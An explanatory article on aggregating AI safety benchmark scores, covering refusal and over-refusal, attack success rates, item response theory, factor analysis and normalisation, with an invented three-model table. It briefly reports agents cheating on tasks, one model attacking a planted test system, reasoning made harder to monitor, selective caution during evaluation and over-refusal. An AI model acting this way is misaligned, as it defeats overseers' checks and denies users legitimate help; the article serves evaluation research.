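# Combining the results of many AI safety benchmarks into one judgment

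## What safety benchmarks report and what a decision needs

Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, test each new model for dangerous or unwanted behaviour before they release it. Independent evaluators and government institutes also run their own tests. Much of this testing relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring a model's responses. A safety benchmark tests for harmful behaviour, such as explaining how to make a weapon or obeying a hostile instruction in an email. A single model can go through dozens of these benchmarks. Someone must then combine the results into one judgment, such as whether one model is safer than another or whether the company may release the model. There are many ways to combine them, and different methods sometimes produce different judgments.

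### From a response to a score matrix

An item is a single question or task. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, treats multiple-choice questions as one common kind. A short program can mark those. Most safety items are harder to mark because the model writes free text and somebody has to decide whether the text was harmful.

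The judge is whoever or whatever makes that decision. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as a function that takes a request and a response and returns 1 or 0. The judge can be a person, a simple program that searches the response for a fixed string of words, or a second language model, which usually follows a rubric (a grading scheme with explicit criteria for each mark). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check a model judge against human judgments on a representative sample.

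The score is then usually a proportion. If a benchmark has n items and the judge returns J = 1 for each response that passes, the score is

s = (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ) / n,

so 194 passes out of 200 make 97%. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely on pass-or-fail proportions of this sort as their main or only measure. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish levels of severity. On the rest, a response with a working recipe for a poison and a response with one careless hint cost the model the same, once the judge has failed both.

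Scoring several models on several benchmarks produces a score matrix, a table with one row per model, one column per benchmark and a score in each cell. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) presents one with 24 rows and five columns. The smallest of its five benchmarks has 100 prompts and the largest has 58,492 questions about social bias, but the cells don't show this difference in size.

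An aggregation rule turns a score matrix into one number per model, a ranking or a verdict. For example, a rule might average each model's scores or reject every model that falls below 80% on any benchmark. Several published safety indexes combine results with rules like these.

### The usual measures, and which way they count

The oldest and simplest safety measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a test report of the kind developers publish with a release, gives a similar measure called the "harmless response rate", the share of harmful prompts for which the response did not help with the harm. A higher rate is better, and responses that steer the user somewhere safe count toward it as well as refusals.

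A model could score 100% on this measure by refusing everything, so evaluators also measure over-refusal, which is how often a model refuses harmless requests. Even good models can rank differently on the two measures. In Anthropic's consumer app, Claude Sonnet 5 had the best harmless response rate of four models (99.20%) but also the worst over-refusal rate (1.54%). When Anthropic tested the models without the app's standing instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best harmless response rate and Claude Fable 5 had the lowest over-refusal rate.

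Attack success rate is the fraction of attacks that the judge counts as successful, and lower is better. Some attacks are jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Others are prompt injections, which are malicious instructions in a web page, email or file that an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) reads while working.

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts. On one prompt injection benchmark, Anthropic reports that an attacker had a 0.2% chance of success against Opus 5 with one attempt and a 2.0% chance within fifteen. For the older Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5% and 5.5%. Opus 5 is harder to attack on both measures, but comparing its fifteen-attempt figure with Opus 4.8's one-attempt figure would make it look four times as easy to attack. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this kind of mistake to comparing two-year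 survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one.

Some developers report the share of attacks that fail instead of the share that succeed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a "defender success rate" of 99.79% on the company's own prompt injection tests (higher is better) and an attack success rate of 8.5% within fifteen attempts on an outside benchmark (lower is better). Both figures describe the same model and the same type of attack, but they do not add up to 100% because the specific attacks and the number of attempts differ.

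Truthfulness tests need to distinguish at least three outcomes, because a model can be right, be wrong or decline to answer. For a factual quiz that models take without web access, Anthropic reports a net score, which is the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones, with abstentions counted as zero. Opus 5 was more accurate than Opus 4.8 on this quiz but also gave more false answers, because it abstained less. Which model is more truthful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

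Newer measures test how agents behave. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of its own safety tests, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The figure was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. OpenAI tests for something similar by giving models very hard hacking exercises and hiding a second, easier target in the system running the test, which agents should leave alone. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

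Gray Swan's tracker reports sycophancy (excessive praise or agreement) as a percentage, while Anthropic's card scores it on a scale that runs up to 10. Lower is better in both. For a few measures, the best score is neither the highest nor the lowest. Anthropic's bias score is best at zero, with positive scores when a model's errors lean towards social stereotypes and negative scores when they lean away.

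Subtracting from 100% turns a rate where lower is better into one where higher is better, so cheating in 8.0% of runs becomes no cheating in 92.0%. Converting a mark out of 10, or a score whose best value is in the middle of its range, takes more thought.

### Why people combine results

An aggregation rule is unnecessary when one model does at least as well as another on every measure. GPT-6 Astra comes close to this, since it did as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol across OpenAI's tests of safe responses to challenging prompts. But the model's system card also reports that its written reasoning has become harder to monitor, because the model controls it better and is less likely to put incriminating information there. An overall verdict still requires weighing this loss against the gains.

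There are also many results to consider. Gray Swan's tracker has 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports, presented benchmark by benchmark. People with little time have to use results like these to make decisions, such as which one model to buy. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards institute about its draft guidance, names procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the users of evaluation reports.

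A fixed public combination also makes it harder for developers to choose the tests that make their models look good. Kaiyom and colleagues cite a survey that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. They add that developers generally reported a narrow and idiosyncratic selection.

Officials who decline to combine benchmark scores formally still have to weigh them against each other to reach a decision. An official who reads down eight columns of scores and concludes that one model "looks safest overall" has applied an aggregation rule that nobody else can inspect.

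The problem with any rule for combining results is that a different rule can reverse the ranking of two models, even though neither model's behaviour has changed. Anthropic's card contains a small example. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, against models with reasoning mode on and filters checking incoming material. It succeeded in 0.18% of attempts against Opus 5 and 0.09% against Sonnet 5, so Sonnet 5 did better by that measure. But at least one attempt succeeded in four scenarios for Opus 5 and five for Sonnet 5, so Opus 5 did better when scenarios were counted instead. A gap of one scenario could easily be chance, but the same reversal can happen whenever the successful attacks against one model are more numerous but concentrated in fewer scenarios.

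### Three invented models

The scores in the following table are invented. All are percentages, and higher always means safer or better. Each benchmark has 200 items, so one item is worth half a percentage point.

| Model (invented) | Plain harmful requests refused | Jailbreaks resisted | Biological misuse refused | Prompt injections resisted | Truthful answers | Sycophancy avoided | Agent runs without cheating | Harmless requests answered |
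|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 97 | 60 | 95 | 90 | 92 | 94 | 94 |
| B | 97 | 91 | 91 | 90 | 88 | 89 | 90 | 92 |
| C | 100 | 99 | 98 | 99 | 86 | 86 | 86 | 80 |

Model A has one severe failure. Its score of 60 in the third column means that it did not refuse 80 of the 200 requests for help with biological misuse, compared with 18 for B and 4 for C. A scores higher than B in every other column, though its lead on plain harmful requests is one point, or two items.

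Model B's scores are even, ranging from 88 to 97. It has no glaring weakness, but it does not come first in any column.

Model C scores highest on the four benchmarks that reward refusing and resisting, and lowest on the other four. It refused 40 of 200 harmless requests, compared with 12 for A and 16 for B. It also cheated in 28 of its 200 agent runs, more than twice as often as A, so excessive caution is not its only weakness.

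None of the three models matches or beats another in every column, and common ways of summarising the rows put different models first.

### Ranking, accepting and tracking

People use a table like this one to make three different decisions, and each requires different information. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science starts with the purpose of the evaluation, because it affects every later choice, from which benchmarks to run to how to report the scores.

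If the purpose is to rank A, B and C, only differences between the rows matter, and the main requirement is that all three models took the same test. The network wants scoring criteria, rubrics and graders to be identical for every model compared. It is less strict about prompts. A tester measuring what each model can do may have to tailor the prompt to each one, because a prompt that works badly on a model reveals little about its abilities.

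Ranking also needs benchmarks that separate the models. A saturated benchmark, on which almost every model scores near the maximum, no longer separates them. Anthropic retired a prompt injection benchmark in 2026 because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, "leaving little signal to distinguish successive models". The first column of the invented table, where scores run from 97 to 100, is nearly saturated.

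A model's rank among the three does not show whether it is safe enough to release, because all three might be, or none. That decision needs a standard from outside the table for how many failures of a given kind are tolerable, given the harm each could do and the other protections around the model. For example, A's row does not show whether 80 unrefused requests about biological misuse rule out a release. That depends on what the answers contained, who could have used them and whether a separate filter would have stopped them.

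Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons, and it released the model with real-time filters, access controls and other protections against that use. It also concluded that Opus 5 does not cross a higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons, partly because other evidence showed that Claude Mythos 5 was stronger in this field. A ranking can therefore help decide whether a model is acceptable, provided that somebody has already judged the model it is compared with.

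The choice of statistic changes too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using mean accuracy to measure typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess risk. Saturated benchmarks regain some value, because a test that every decent model passes will still expose one that fails it. Even a perfect result has limits. GPT-6 Astra made no attacks on the planted shortcut, but OpenAI cautions that this result comes from two planted services in unusually hard exercises and does not establish that the model would respect every boundary elsewhere.

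Tracking change between versions of a model is difficult because the test changes too, although the task needs only two rows of scores and looks like the easiest of the three. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets evolve, so readers should generally not compare scores in an older system card directly with those in the new one. It publishes fresh figures for earlier models alongside the new model's.

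A comparison can be biased even when its figures are new. For one of its jailbreak benchmarks, OpenAI used attacking models instructed to break earlier GPT models, and it says it therefore expected lower refusal rates from GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the newer model's lead comes from the choice of attacks. To partly check how far the improvement generalises, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that it had not used to produce training data.

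Uncombined results are also useful for tracking changes between versions of a model. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to check that Astra withstands them, a practice software engineers call regression testing. An average over many benchmarks can hide the losses that testers are looking for, because gains on other benchmarks can offset them. Sometimes the error is in the testing. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on its health benchmarks after finding a misconfiguration in the earlier runs.

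## Checking what each benchmark measures

Before adding two scores, an evaluator needs to know how the benchmarks relate. If they measure the same behaviour, the second mostly repeats the first. If they measure different behaviours, the total depends on how much each one matters. If they measure opposite tendencies, so that models that do well on one usually do badly on the other, adding the scores cancels part of what each benchmark detected. The benchmarks' names often don't show which case applies.

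In psychology, a construct is the property a test is supposed to measure, such as truthfulness. A test has construct validity if its scores reflect that property. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the usual statistical check, which is that scores from two tests of the same construct should rise and fall together, and more closely than scores from tests of different constructs. If scores on two mathematics benchmarks correlate no more strongly with each other than with scores on a history quiz, it is hard to justify saying that the benchmarks measure mathematics.

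Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran this kind of check on 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They gave benchmarks with similar aims the same label, then calculated the Spearman correlation for each pair, which shows how similarly two benchmarks rank the models, from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). Benchmarks that shared a capability label, such as reasoning, consistently produced similar rankings. Among benchmarks labelled refusal, bias or safety detection, the correlations varied widely and were often close to zero or negative. Desai and colleagues don't treat this as evidence that the benchmarks are poorly constructed, since a safety concept can have several parts. However, two benchmarks described as refusal tests may be measuring different things.

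### Item response theory

A plain pass rate treats every item alike. A model that fails a difficult jailbreak loses as much as one that fails a blunt request that nearly every other model refuses. Item response theory (IRT), a statistical method from human testing, separates the test-taker's tendencies from the difficulty of the questions. Its two-parameter model gives the probability that a model passes an item as

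P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The symbol θ stands for the model's ability, a technical term here for its tendency to give whatever response the benchmark rewards. On a refusal benchmark, high ability only means that the model refuses many of the requests. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. The item's discrimination, a, is how steeply the chance of passing rises around that point. The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

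Take two invented items and two invented models, with abilities of 0 and 2.

| Item | Chance of passing, θ = 0 | Chance of passing, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt request (a = 1, b = −1) | σ(1) = 73% | σ(3) = 95% |
| Jailbreak (a = 2, b = 1) | σ(−2) = 12% | σ(2) = 88% |

The models differ by 22 percentage points on the blunt request and by 76 on the jailbreak, so the jailbreak distinguishes them much better. In a real analysis, a, b and θ are unknown at the start, and a program searches for the values that best fit the record of which models passed which items.

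IRT can separate models that have nearly identical pass rates. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted the two-parameter model to six safety benchmarks. On one of them, Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Ranking the models by estimated ability gave almost the same order as ranking them by pass rate (a correlation of at least 0.97 on every benchmark), so the method mostly widens the gaps between models at the top. For models that fail only a few of 1,000 items, those gaps depend on those few responses. Spagliardi and colleagues also warn that an item's difficulty and discrimination hold only for the group of models tested.

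### Factor analysis and the eight-benchmark study

Factor analysis looks for a small number of latent factors that could produce the correlations between tests. Suppose that pupils who do well in algebra also do well in geometry, and those who do well in French also do well in Spanish, but the two pairs of subjects are only weakly correlated with each other. Two factors, roughly mathematics and languages, would then account for most of the differences between pupils' scores. The remaining differences are specific to one test or are noise. A test's loading on a factor is how closely its scores follow that factor, and a negative loading means that the scores fall as the factor rises. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) applies factor analysis to language models and describes the analogy with human test-takers as mathematical rather than cognitive.

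In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published the largest study of this kind on safety benchmarks, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues. They collected responses from 192 models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items, and dropped items on which every model got the same result. They fitted the two-parameter item response model to each benchmark separately, which gave each model up to eight ability estimates. Then they ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with a valid score for every remaining item.

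One factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' abilities, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Factor | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Refusal strictness | Language model |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Refusal strictness | Fine-tuned language model |
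| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Refusal strictness | Language model |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Refusal strictness, reversed | Language model |
| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | Truthfulness | Text-similarity program |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Truthfulness | Classifier |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Contextual harm | Search for fixed strings |
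| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm in health requests | Contextual harm | Search for fixed strings |

Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, so the two benchmarks measure largely the same behaviour. Both correlated negatively with OR-Bench-Hard (−0.77 to −0.67), so models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Truthfulness was almost uncorrelated with refusal strictness (0.01), while contextual harm was moderately correlated with it (0.65).

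The exact number of factors is uncertain. Some statistical criteria supported two instead of three, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion. A separate analysis of the individual items also rejected a single factor. The names of the factors are less well supported, and the researchers present them as summaries of which benchmarks go together.

One reason to doubt the factors' names is that each of the three factors matches a different way of scoring. All four benchmarks on refusal strictness used language models as judges, both on contextual harm used a search for fixed strings, and the two on truthfulness used other automatic scorers. Do-Not-Answer tests refusal, yet it shares a factor with TruthfulQA. Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared concept did, so some of the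 separation between the three factors could come from the scoring methods. The opposition between refusing and over-refusing is harder to explain that way, because language models judged the benchmarks on both sides. Desai and colleagues also found a strong negative correlation between refusal and over-refusal benchmarks in their own set of models.

### When a gain on one column is a loss on another

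If refusing more requests raises a model's score on one benchmark and lowers it on another, a developer can raise the average score by making the model refuse more, provided that enough of the benchmarks reward refusing. The model may be no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

In the invented table, for example, model C leads model B by 3 points on plain harmful requests, 8 on jailbreaks and 7 on biological misuse, but trails it by 12 on harmless requests answered. If C refuses more requests of every kind, that would explain all four gaps. Averaging the four columns puts C ahead, by 94.25 to 92.75, because three of them reward refusing and only one penalises it. Averaging only the plain harmful requests and the harmless ones puts B ahead, by 94.5 to 90.

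Reversing a benchmark that disagrees with the others makes a composite more consistent, but can change what it measures. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, each scored in its usual direction. The mean correlation between the three was −0.18, and a test of 25 items, chosen to suit each model, reproduced the composite's ranking of new models with a correlation of 0.79. When they reversed OR-Bench-Hard, the mean correlation between benchmarks rose to 0.78 and the correlation between rankings rose to 0.96. The reversed composite is easier to measure because its parts agree, but it measures strictness and gives a model credit for refusing harmless requests. An evaluator who wants a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones has to keep the original direction, and can report the two results separately to show the trade-off.

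The trade-off may not extend to agents. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models' scores on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, with their ability to recognise harmless records of agents' behaviour on another benchmark, R-Judge. The correlation was −0.64 across seven models, which looked like the same conflict between caution and accuracy, but +0.02 across 18. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. With three models, as in the invented table, and no ties, a Spearman correlation can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1, so it will always look substantial. Checking how benchmarks relate takes many more models than an evaluator usually wants to compare, so the evidence generally has to come from someone else's larger study.

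IRT also helps show whether a model behaved normally during the test. A model that fails easy items but passes hard ones is suspicious, even if its total score looks ordinary. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, sometimes on every item and sometimes only on selected ones. A check for unusual response patterns, set to a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of normal models, caught at least 80% of the selective cases under each wording of the instruction, but only 35% of the cases where the model was cautious on every item. Comparing a model's estimated ability with an earlier estimate caught most of the rest. A model trained to hide its behaviour, rather than instructed to be cautious, might be harder to catch.

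### The audit of HELM Safety

A single benchmark can also mix several behaviours. HELM Safety is a public leaderboard that averages five benchmarks into one score. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined whether its results reflect a single tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and found four benchmarks that could plausibly measure that tendency.

Three of the four benchmarks were saturated. Across 81 models, the average pass rates on Anthropic Red Team, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful part of XSTest were between 92% and 94%. AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* entry in a Stanford database of benchmark responses also marks it as saturated. Only HarmBench, with an average pass rate of 67%, still separated the models well enough to analyse. Most of the differences between models in an average of the four would therefore come from HarmBench, even though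 the average would look like a broad measure of refusal.

Saturation depends on the pass mark as well as the models. Stewart and colleagues counted a response as a pass only if both language-model judges gave it full marks. In the data that Spagliardi and colleagues used, 19 of 77 models scored above 95% on HarmBench.

To test whether HarmBench measures one trait, Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the responses, fitted several versions of IRT to the rest and used each version to predict the hidden ones. They repeated this with five different splits. Their main measure was log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the predicted probability of the actual outcome. Lower is better, and giving every outcome a 50% chance scores 0.693.

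| Version of IRT fitted to HarmBench | Log-loss on hidden responses |
|---|---|
| One dimension, two-parameter model | 0.470 |
| One dimension, with a minimum chance of passing added for each item | 0.322 |
| Two to ten dimensions without preset meanings | 0.282 to 0.287 |
| Three dimensions: direct requests, requests within a longer scenario, copyright | 0.258 |
| Seven dimensions: one for each subject area | 0.255 |

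The fairest comparison is between 0.322 and 0.258. The figure of 0.470 probably exaggerates how badly a single dimension does, because a simpler one-dimensional version, in which every item had the same discrimination, scored 0.330. The remaining gap is moderate, equivalent to raising the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the true outcome from about 72% to 77%, but the three-dimensional version scored better on all five splits.

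Copyright items explain part of the difference. A hundred of the 398 items are requests to reproduce copyrighted text, and whether a model does so depends largely on what it memorised in training. But when Stewart and colleagues removed those items, two dimensions still predicted better than one, by 0.278 to 0.293. Direct requests and requests within a longer scenario were closely related (correlation 0.785) but not interchangeable.

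The audit also compared OpenAI's models with Anthropic's. Among models with the same estimated overall ability, the two companies' models performed differently on 13 items. When models were matched on separate scores for the three kinds of request, only one such item remained. The original differences may therefore have come from combining several behaviours in one score, rather than from how each company trains its models on those subjects. Stewart and colleagues caution that the separate scores could also hide real differences between the companies.

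The paper gives several other reasons for caution. The 81 models are a convenience sample, and models from the same developer share training methods, so their results are not independent. The comparison of companies used only 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic. There were far more items than models, which makes complicated versions of IRT hard to fit. The results also depend on the two judges and the strict pass mark. The audit rules out a single dimension for these models but does not establish how many there are.

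*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) found something much closer to a single trait. It scored 24 models on 37 behaviours related to alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. One factor explained 60.2% of the variance, and 95.3% of the correlations between behaviours were positive. The exception was self-preservation, which had a slightly negative loading. The study had fewer models than behaviours, and all its scores came from one set of tests. A shared method can make results agree more closely, and the eight benchmarks in the larger study came from different teams and used different judges. Even so, the study is a reason to check each collection of benchmarks instead of assuming that safety always splits into the same parts.

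### Whether safety scores track general capability

A safety benchmark may mostly measure how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this on dozens of models in *Safetywashing*. They calculated a capability score for each model from knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, using the single combination of scores that captured the most variation between models. They then correlated this capability score with results on safety benchmarks, all scored so that higher meant safer.

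The correlation with capability was 0.81 for TruthfulQA and 0.82 for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge. It was negative for resistance to three kinds of jailbreak (−0.28 to −0.43), for avoiding sycophancy (−0.67), and for a benchmark that counts hazardous biological knowledge against a model (−0.88). Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability, and warned that developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

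Those results describe models more than two years old, but later tests support part of the conclusion. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others of the same kind. The correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. These findings held for models released before October 2024 and for those released after. One common bias measure, accuracy on a benchmark called BBQ, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In a typical BBQ item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model can miss it because of prejudice or poor reasoning.

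The choice of metric can change what a single benchmark appears to measure. On R-Judge, Wang and colleagues found that general knowledge had a correlation of 0.71 with balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 with the share of safe records that a model recognised as safe. R-Judge's main metric, F1, gives no direct credit for recognising safe records. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge π is 0.527, so the program would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models tested, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

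Weak models can also look safe because they fail at the tasks they attempt. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a failed attempt counts towards safety. Of the 18 models Wang and colleagues compared, Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score, but this small model recognised only 4% of R-Judge's safe records as safe. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, excludes runs in which the agent failed to carry out the task. On that benchmark, more capable models were generally safer.

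*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models handle human rights in realistic situations, found little connection in newer models between capability and avoiding harm. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on harm, where a higher score is safer. The relationship varies so much between benchmarks that an evaluator has to measure it for each one. If scores on most of the benchmarks rise with capability, the composite will tend to rank the most capable model as the safest.

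### Composites that do not measure one trait

A composite can be useful even if its parts have no common cause. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. It adds marks for five signs, including heart rate and breathing, that need not rise and fall together. *A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires* (2025) distinguishes reflective measures from formative ones. In a reflective measure, the trait causes the results, as knowledge of French causes good marks in two French tests. The Apgar score is formative because the five signs make up the thing it measures, the newborn's condition.

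If a safety composite is formative, a low correlation between its benchmarks does not count against it. A company may care about both biological misuse and truthful answers, whether or not scores on the two are correlated. Stewart and colleagues accept that such a composite can still rank models on overall safety, and that this is enough for some purposes.

Such a composite can show only that one model did better than another on these benchmarks, given these weights. Two models with the same total can differ sharply on one behaviour, so a higher total doesn't show that a model is safer in any particular respect. It also gives little reason to expect good results on an untested behaviour, since that prediction relies on a common cause behind the scores. Removing a benchmark also changes what the composite means. Dropping one of two French tests leaves a less precise measure of French, but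 dropping biological misuse from the invented table would leave a definition of safety under which A's 80 failures don't count.

Agreement between the columns can't validate a formative composite, so the evidence has to come from outside it. For the Apgar score, that means comparing the total with what later happens to the babies. For a safety composite, it would mean checking whether models with higher scores cause less harm in use. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that safety evaluators have barely begun to gather such evidence.

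## Putting unlike scores on a common scale

The simplest composite score is the mean. In the invented table, the mean of the eight percentages is 91.75 for model C, 91.0 for B and 90.0 for A. A percentage point counts equally on every benchmark in this calculation. Each benchmark has 200 items, so a percentage point is two items, and a model can make up for two more failures on biological misuse by flattering users in two fewer cases, even though two failures don't represent the same amount of harm on every benchmark.

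Many benchmarks use different units, so evaluators convert the scores before combining them. Every conversion involves an assumption about which differences are equal, and changing that assumption can change the ranking.

### What arithmetic each kind of scale permits

In the 1940s, the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted measurement scales into types according to how much someone can change the numbers without losing information.

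| Scale | Changes that lose no information | Averages it supports | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Median | Places on a leaderboard |
| Interval | x → rx + t, with r > 0 | Median, mean | Temperature in Celsius, ability in item response theory |
| Ratio | x → rx, with r > 0 | Median, mean, geometric mean | Training time, number of successful attacks |

*Aggregation functions for decision making* (2009) calls a statement about measurements meaningful if no permitted change of scale affects whether it is true. For this reason, *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021), a paper about testing search engines, allows medians on ordinal scales but means only on interval and ratio scales.

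Suppose a judge grades harmful responses from 1 (mild) to 4 (severe). One model's three harmful responses get grades of 1, 1 and 4, and another's get 2, 2 and 3. The first model has the lower mean, 2.0 against 2.3. If the judge relabels the top grade from 4 to 10, the order of the grades stays the same, but the first model's mean rises to 4.0 and it looks worse than the second. The medians, 1 and 2, don't change. To justify using the means, an evaluator has to show how much worse each grade is than the one below it. Yu and colleagues found that only 14 of the 36 safety benchmarks that grade severity gave a principled justification for their levels.

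The difference between interval and ratio scales matters whenever a conversion divides one score by another. OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) gives an example that combines temperature and humidity in two countries by dividing each figure by the leading country's figure and averaging the results. One country's composite rises very slightly from 2003 to 2004 if the temperatures are in Celsius, but falls if the same temperatures are in Fahrenheit. This happens because the zero on each temperature scale is arbitrary, so the ratios have no fixed meaning. Ability scores from item response theory have the same limitation. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) classes them as interval measurements, so a model with an ability of 2 is not twice as able as one with an ability of 1.

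A pass rate is harder to classify. It has a true zero and supports every kind of average when treated as a count of passes on a particular set of items, but it might be only ordinal as a measure of safety, because nobody has shown that a rise from 60% to 70% reduces harm by as much as a rise from 89% to 99%. Domínguez-Torreiro (2023) writes in *Step 4. Normalisation*, a European Commission training course, that a mean can be used only if equal differences between the numbers represent equal differences in the real world.

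Some statisticians think people apply these categories too rigidly. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that software designers who build Stevens's types into their programs ignore long-standing criticisms and later advances in data analysis. An average of severity grades can still be informative if the levels are roughly evenly spaced. Analysts can test a conclusion based on such an average by checking whether it holds under other plausible spacings, and the conclusion in the example above does not.

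### Reversing direction and rescaling the range

Before averaging, an evaluator has to make sure that higher scores are either better on every benchmark or worse on every benchmark. Subtracting a percentage from 100% reverses its direction, and more generally a score s on a scale from L to U becomes L + U − s. Some benchmarks change the sign instead, as *TML-Bench* (2026), a test of data science agents, does with its error measures. If the best value is in the middle, as with Anthropic's bias score, the evaluator can use the distance from that value, which assumes that errors of the same size in either direction are equally bad.

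Reversing a score by division is riskier. One model might fail 1% of runs on one benchmark and 19% on another, while a second model fails 10% on both. Their mean failure rates are equal. In runs per failure, however, the first model scores 100 and about 5, for a mean of 53, while the second scores 10 on both, so the first looks about five times as safe.

Even when all benchmarks are scored in the same direction, the one with the widest spread has the most influence on an average. *What are the best systems?* (2022) showed this with synthetic scores. Doubling the scores on one task produced an error of more than 90% in a ranking by averages, while a ranking based only on the systems' order on each task didn't change.

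Min–max rescaling gives every benchmark the same spread. Its formula is

x = (s − min) / (max − min),

where min and max are the lowest and highest scores on that benchmark among the models tested. The worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1. *TML-Bench* uses this method for its leaderboard. Applied to the invented table, it gives the following.

| Benchmark | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests refused | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
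| Jailbreaks resisted | 0.75 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Biological misuse refused | 0.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Prompt injections resisted | 0.56 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Truthful answers | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Sycophancy avoided | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Agent runs without cheating | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Harmless requests answered | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| **Mean** | **0.70** | **0.40** | **0.50** |

Rescaling moves Model A from last place to first. In the raw scores, A leads B by a total of 23 points across seven benchmarks but trails by 31 on biological misuse, so B ranks higher. Rescaling shrinks B's 31-point lead to 0.82 and turns A's one-point lead on plain harmful requests into 0.33. One item on plain harmful requests, which is nearly saturated, now changes a model's score about 13 times as much as one item on biological misuse.

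Min–max rescaling therefore assumes that the gap between the best and worst model matters equally on every benchmark. That is reasonable if the differences in spread come from arbitrary units. It is hard to defend here, because A really did answer far more requests for help with biological misuse, which is why that column has a wide spread.

The result also depends on which models are in the table. Without A, rescaling gives the better of B and C a one on each benchmark and the other a zero. Each is better on four benchmarks, so both have a mean of 0.50. Adding A puts C ahead of B by 0.10, though neither model has changed. The OECD recommends recalculating older composites when new data change a minimum or maximum.

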